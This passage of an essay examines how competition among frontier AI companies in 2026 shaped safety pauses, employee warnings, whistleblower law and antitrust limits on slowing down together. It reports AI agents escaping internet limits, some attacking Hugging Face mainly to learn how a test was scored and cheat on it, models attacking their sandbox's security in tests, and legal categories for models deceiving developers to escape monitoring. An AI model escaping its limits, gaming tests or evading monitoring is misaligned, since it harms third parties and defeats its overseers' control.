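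On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out protections against a model acting against its developer's wishes, which OpenAI's safety framework requires for such models. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it had no evidence that this one could. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the danger, but its list of required safeguards makes no exception for models that lack it. Even if OpenAI did break its own rules, the timing of the release doesn't prove that Anthropic's launch was the reason.

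Anthropic has also relaxed a standard shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next level of security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. This judgement may be sound, but a company about to launch a model would have had a reason to reach it even if it were not.

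### Companies that slowed down

The clearest evidence that companies can slow down despite competition is that OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, both times after its models got past limits on their internet access. In one case, they broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August, describes "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI also began monitoring every training run in which its most capable models used tools. This monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the runs themselves. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

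On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would slow the release of a model called Astra because it might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a frontier company committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice it stopped much of the work on Astra and let some continue under its strictest security. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its new safeguards sufficient. Two days later it launched the model for a limited set of organisations.

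The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped the training run in which an agent had got online on 20 September, and then halted all training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models. Its conditions for resuming were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI resumed on 1 October and cut off internet access during frontier training. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in its internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI restarted before outsiders had stopped finding weaknesses, though it may have judged correctly that its new barriers were enough despite them.

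By November OpenAI had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slowed its releases.

These pauses are evidence that a company in a race can slow down alone. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither had promised to wait for the other. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Competition may still limit how long such restraint can last, as the pauses took days or weeks and most of the work then resumed.

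On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had slowed down, suspending some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. A company can therefore hold back for weeks without outsiders knowing, so public announcements probably understate how often companies do this.

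Anthropic had shown a different kind of restraint in April. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to large technology companies, including its rival Google, and to about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but it also seemed to be ahead in this ability, and in the Armstrong model a leader with a comfortable margin can take precautions without losing the race. Limited computing power may also have made a general release difficult. The case is evidence that a company in the lead may hold back, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a rival close behind.

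Companies under the same pressure also produce models that behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts are hard to compare without knowing how many tests each model took. Models from the same company can also differ widely. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI made this improvement while its rivals were as close as ever, so competition evidently doesn't stop a company from making its models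 better behaved. Competition may reward this kind of progress, because customers want agents that respect limits, but it doesn't reward a precaution that only delays a release.

### The less careful rival

AI companies that warn of catastrophe but keep building usually argue that others would take their place if they stopped. Anthropic argues that careful developers who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research, and careless ones would take the lead.

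The argument assumes that the rival would develop the same AI anyway, and about as soon. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one company's restraint in a close race makes nobody safer, but in Gan's model it lowers the risk. The argument also assumes that the company's safety work removes more danger than its own progress adds, and nobody has measured either amount.

Another problem is that every company can believe it is the careful one. OpenAI's founders worried about Google's dominance in AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Each group added a strong competitor, which makes a race more dangerous in most of the models. The argument also gives no reason to race against a rival who is just as careful. OpenAI's 2018 charter applied this reasoning by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it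 instead. Anthropic's current policy promises careful competitors only that it will match their precautions.

In an open letter to researchers dated 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, asks employees who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio 2026). He says he fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning" himself. Because he loved his research, he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time.

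The companies' argument could be true even if it is convenient for them, but its convenience is a reason to examine it more closely. Bengio had made a stronger objection two weeks earlier in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that the companies admit their products could be catastrophic and have no convincing technical solution, yet they cite a race to build more powerful systems, which increases the risk. Each company treats the race as imposed by its rivals, although those rivals are also responding to its progress.

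If employees follow Bengio's advice, the staff who remain may care less about safety, but departures can also put pressure on an employer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without its August pause. If he is right, competition for staff helped to slow the company down. Employees have this influence only as long as their managers believe they might leave.

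### How much of this is competition?

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had the same rivals, similar plans to raise money from investors, and the same voluntary federal review of new models, but one announced a pause and the other said it didn't need one. Competition, investors and the lack of binding federal rules can't easily explain why they acted differently, since both companies faced much the same conditions. Differences in management or in how each company judged its own risks are more likely explanations.

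Risk estimates also help explain why OpenAI changed course when it did. Its rivals were as close in August as in June, but by August an incident had shown what its models could do. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the AI companies. The change of course fits most of the formal models, in which greater danger favours restraint. Risk estimates may also help explain the shorter tests of 2025. OpenAI said in the framework it published that April that it believed its models were not yet capable of severe harm, and a company that believed this might have cut its testing even without rivals.

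None of these comparisons can measure the effect of competition. Two companies under equal pressure may behave differently, and both may still be going much faster than they would without that pressure. For example, OpenAI might have paused for six months if it had had no competitors.

The other explanations are hard to separate from competition. Investors who want quick returns would hurry a monopolist too, but they are more impatient when a rival might take the market. The absence of rules is itself one of the conditions that make a multipolar trap. But a Californian law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers a reason to promise less, whatever their rivals do, because it requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic rewrote its policy the next month, but it covers its legal duties in separate documents, so the law is less likely to have been the motive.

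To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need cases in which competitive pressure changed and little else did. A rival's surprise launch comes close. Researchers would need to compare the number of days of testing a company had planned before the launch with the number it carried out afterwards, and do the same for models that were in testing when no rival launched anything. If companies shortened their tests mainly after surprise launches, competition would be the likely cause. Researchers could also use the dates on which a company set or changed its conditions for ending a pause to check whether those decisions followed a rival's launch.

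Only the companies have these records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If that documentation included the planned and actual length of each test, and companies let outsiders see it, researchers could begin to make the comparison.

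## What AI companies and their staff say about the danger, and what they leave out

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, although their companies were competing for the same customers and researchers. Altman also wrote in a blog post that year that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world" (quoted in The Irish Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). In September 2026 all three men backed a slower pace of development.

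Competition therefore doesn't stop companies from warning about AI in general, perhaps because such warnings do them little harm. The 2023 statement names no company, model or incident, so a customer frightened by it has no reason to leave OpenAI for Google, and rivals learn nothing from it. A company has more to lose by describing its own accidents, its unreleased models or its doubts about a launch, and outsiders hear much less about these.

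### A statement by 1,171 employees

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make slowing down possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

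The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic staff signed the same text as their chief executive, so their signatures don't show that they could safely contradict the company.

The list of names may matter more than the request. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In a stag hunt, each side has to believe that the other also sees the danger, and over a thousand signatures from rival companies are some evidence that it does. The signatures also help worried employees, like the silent engineers in the example based on Kuran's theory, find out that others share their concern.

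Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks without any promise from its rivals. Gao may still be right, because this was not a full stop. But employees know more about the pressure they feel than about how their company will respond to it. Some also describe that pressure differently. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which the problem is purely one of coordination and that they could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

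### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his posts, in which he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

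Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Messages between employees support him. In a group chat quoted by The Irish Times, one person at Anthropic wrote of his comments, "It's just public-facing now." The newspaper also spoke to a dozen employees at several companies. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, but staff wrote the messages to one another.

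Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He also wrote that the risk from current models was low. Evidently, a current employee can say in public that the company doesn't know how to control what it may soon build.

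Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months, told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He feared that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners later. Anthropic had recently said that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

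David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI by early October. In three and a half years there, he helped write its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He then wrote in an essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

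Robinson mainly blamed OpenAI's culture. He described people who had succeeded through extreme confidence and whose approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism" about fixing problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to borrow expertise from other fields that handle dangerous technology, and to develop better science before building much more capable systems. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Its pauses that summer and autumn support the claim about slowing down.

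Coxon and Robinson both describe haste, but they explain it differently. If Coxon is right, an agreement between rivals should help a great deal, whereas Robinson's explanation implies that the same people might be almost as careless without rivals. Neither man could observe OpenAI without competitors, so their accounts can't show which explanation is right.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people suspect that AI companies' warnings about their products are advertising. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and it may benefit if frightened governments adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, encourages people to apply the same suspicion to her, because an AI company pays her salary.

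Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and his own case is hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their shares vest, so by leaving after four he gave up any gain from a higher valuation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, signed the 2023 statement, and neither ran a company that sold AI. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

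Many AI researchers outside the leading companies share the fear to some degree. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, respondents put the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 18 per cent on average, with a median of 10 per cent. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered the question and that only about a tenth of those invited took part. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that when nearly 4,000 AI researchers described their concerns in their own words, most did not mention extinction. Deliberate misuse came up in 10.6 per cent of their answers. The two results are compatible because someone may think extinction is 10 per cent likely and still worry first about fraud.

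These replies are stronger for individuals than for companies, because a company's sincere warning can still be good publicity. A company gives better evidence of sincerity when it publishes something that makes its product look bad without making it look powerful. OpenAI did this when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company found that the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

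### What outsiders rarely hear

AI companies disclosed more of their own accidents in 2026 than would be expected if competition kept them quiet. In July OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then invited the evaluators METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. OpenAI's account was frank, but Hugging Face could have reported the attack anyway. When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, the public usually depends on the developer to disclose it.

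Outsiders know even less about unreleased models. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that companies have often used models internally without deploying safeguards, according to Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who spoke to Fortune and have written with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports that in November, staff at the two companies told Axios they feared new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety. People outside the companies can't easily check these claims.

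Staff doubts about a launch tend to become public only after a dispute. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this uncertainty discourages others from speaking up, because almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

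Another dispute suggests that companies tolerate general warnings more readily than details. On 10 September Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. The next day a colleague, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad to be allowed to say so. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang.

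OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. The company had been investigating a suspected leak about the design of its Astra model, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. It suspected the three of passing details to an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They deny leaking anything. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders said that they had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety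 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Whoever is right, a competitor could learn from the design of a new model, and outside evaluators would want to know about any feature that made the model harder to monitor. OpenAI therefore had a competitive reason to protect information that mattered for safety. The case doesn't prove that competition caused the dismissals, because a company without rivals might also punish leaks and OpenAI has not published its evidence. But the dismissals may affect what others say. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang feared employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

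### Asking the staff

In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54 per cent had done so more than once. The wording is broad enough to cover both someone who didn't mention a chatbot's factual errors and someone who hid a fear of catastrophe, so the figures don't show how often staff at frontier companies keep quiet about a shared danger.

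Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was a reason for 42 per cent, and fear of losing shares in their company was a reason for 40 per cent. Being blacklisted matters only because there are other employers to move to, but a monopolist could also threaten its employees' shares. Neither reason is a fear of helping a rival, although shares give employees a stake in whether their company wins.

Interviews give examples of the same reluctance but do not measure how common it is. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who did not know their company's procedures well and found it uncomfortable to ask. The nonprofit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12. Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, while Neel Nanda of Google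 DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some well-placed people hold these beliefs and will say so on camera, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has documented 6 cases in which insiders raised concerns under their own names and 16 in which they did so anonymously. Nobody knows how many others considered speaking and decided against it. AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey to ask staff at six companies directly about barriers to speaking up. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI can't simply ask for proof of employment, so it plans to screen out impostors partly with trivia questions that only insiders should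 be able to answer.

### Contracts and company policies

For several years, employees leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or lose vested shares they had already earned. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The terms covered any disparagement, so OpenAI could have used them to punish a general warning about the company as easily as a leak. They would have protected OpenAI from embarrassment even if it had no rivals.

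In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They blamed "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). According to VentureBeat, they asked companies to accept four principles:

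- no enforcement of agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent organisations
- a culture in which staff can raise risks publicly if they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. The criticism is hard to weigh, because the agreements the signatories complained about could have kept them from giving details.

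OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found it vague about protections and noted that complaints went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own in December 2025, and OpenAI has since updated its policy, according to The Information.

### What the law now requires

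The Californian law that makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks also makes frontier developers report some accidents. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of incident:

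- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

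A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if nobody was hurt, would probably count only under the last heading.

California keeps these reports out of its public records, so a company can report an accident without alerting customers or giving rivals technical clues. That removes much of the competitive disadvantage of reporting. But rivals who underestimate the danger can't learn from a confidential report unless the government passes on the lesson. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, though they may remove trade secrets. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings companies somewhat closer to the sellers in Grossman's model, who can stay silent but cannot lie.

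California's SB 53 gives employees limited protection. It covers those who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not those who go to the press. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this protection applies only to staff whose job involves critical safety incidents, and excludes contractors and outside evaluators. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although a whistleblower can also sue for damages.

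The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. The office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce such duties since 2 August 2026, but it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). People who work with a developer can report violations anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. EU law did not automatically protect them from retaliation until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The protection now covers employees, contractors and suppliers, though some member states may be slow to apply it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

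The United States has no equivalent federal law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred states from requiring incident reports, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic later said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

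The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. That is a weak objection to a law like California's, which protects reports to officials and managers. Such laws would also bind rivals, so the companies may oppose them more because they fear lawsuits and regulation than because they fear one another.

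## The companies' attempt to slow down together in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a market leader was offering to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors did so too. Over the next six months the heads of several AI companies said publicly that development should slow, and looked for a way to do this together.

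In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. If Anthropic held that view in 2023, it was not in a multipolar trap, because it would have voted against a rule that made every developer pause.

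### Proposals for a referee

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The AI industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. Companies would at first submit new models for review voluntarily, and passing the review might later become a condition of selling them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares this with two rival plans. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from the start, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a plane. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and deny those that did not comply access to frontier models and markets.

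Hassabis's body would resemble the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but nuclear operators listened to that institute partly because a federal regulator could close their plants. Companies would have less reason to heed reviews they could refuse. All three plans dealt mainly with whether a model was safe enough, not with how fast its developer was working on the next one.

### Amodei's three steps

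By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees had asked for the means to slow down, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that he thought a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He believed that an extra year or two to study current models, before they reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

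His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same sort of access as employees. They would check whether it kept its safety promises and would report incidents, as some bank supervisors do from desks inside the banks.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
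- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This order makes sense in a stag hunt, because evaluators could give each company reason to believe the others were holding back.

Altman agreed that the industry had to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Hassabis and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also agreed with Amodei. But they meant different things by "pacing". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk first wrote "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities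 from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, keeping new capabilities from the public while research continues could backfire, because hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

President Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them.

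### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

The second step also faced a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, and judges usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", meaning that no justification is considered. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output.

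A pact to slow down could count as a restriction of output. If the three bakers in a town agreed to bake half as much bread, their customers would get less bread and pay more for it. AI companies that agreed to delay their next models could likewise keep charging for their current ones without fear that a rival would overtake them. A court that saw the pact this way would probably not let the companies argue that it made the world safer.

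The argument might fail even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the idea that competition is good for the public, so judges are reluctant to accept that an industry is too dangerous for competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them.

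The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control.

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that rivals will stop.
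- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a joint pact. One company's failed test would still halt another's work, though, so a court might see an agreement between them.
- If the companies sign a formal pact with one another, the risk is greatest.

Inspections, a duty to notify the other companies and penalties for cheating would make the pact work, and might have saved Steve's pact on the lake. But in an American court they would also help prove that competitors had agreed to limit what they sold. The companies could then face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damage they had caused. A friendly federal administration could not fully protect them, because customers and state governments can also sue.

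Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement among AI companies to slow down. A law that required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger would largely remove this obstacle, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

### What rivals may already tell each other

Competition law is much more lenient about sharing information on dangers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce it, said that companies were unlikely to get into trouble for exchanging technical details of cyberattacks and defences, which they contrasted with prices, production plans and business strategy. By analogy, AI companies should be able to warn each other about flaws in their models, accidents and criminal uses. But discussing training budgets, release dates or the pace of development comes closer to what the law forbids, according to a legal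 analysis on Mondaq.

This distinction helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree about the law. Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that the three needed no waiver to talk about it. Lehane was describing safety talks in general, which the law probably allows, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate their pace. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, this could include limits on computing power for training and on the use of AI to improve AI. The firm also notes that Amodei's essay mentions waivers or government mediation in a footnote.

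These talks are evidence that rivals can speak to each other about the danger. But outsiders don't know how frank the talks were, and the companies may have withheld anything that would have revealed their capabilities.

The officials who enforce competition law saw no need for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for one while also lobbying for regulation. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law allowed some cooperation on safety, and said any frontier company with a concern could have a meeting. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, former officials in the Biden administration, also thought the companies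 needed no exemption.

None of these answers settled whether the companies could agree to slow down. New guidance might not settle it either, because it would cover only what the agencies intended to do, and private plaintiffs could still sue. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts about the question. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One recalled that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition.

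### Are the leaders protecting themselves?

Ferguson's suspicion is strongest when regulation is combined with the exemption. Regulation makes it more expensive to enter an industry, and an exemption lets the companies already in it agree to compete less. With both, the leading AI companies could spend less on new models and keep charging for old ones while regulators kept newcomers out.

Smaller competitors share this worry. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that if AI is as important as its makers say, "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write its rules. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had already accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" in August. Fortune (2026) summarises the charge as using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic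 Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug maker could complete it.

Anthropic was also leading the race when it asked everyone to slow down, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Amodei himself said that one advantage of coordinated pacing was that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

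Anthropic replies that it tries to design rules that slow down the largest developers and help their smaller competitors. A post on the company's behalf, archived by The Code, cites California's SB 53, which has a revenue threshold of $500 million, and safety tests that are stricter for frontier models. This is a good answer for a start-up not planning to build frontier models, but it is less reassuring for a company that hopes to overtake Anthropic. It also does not address the harm to customers if the leaders agree to compete less.

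Trump's and Ferguson's objections are hard to reconcile, because strict regulation would not protect the leading companies from competition if it bankrupted them. A company's motives also matter less than the rule it proposes. Some officials suspected that DuPont wanted a CFC treaty so that it could sell its substitutes, but the treaty still worked. The companies could answer much of Ferguson's objection by supporting limits that Congress writes and a public agency enforces, because they would then need no exemption.

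### The White House accord

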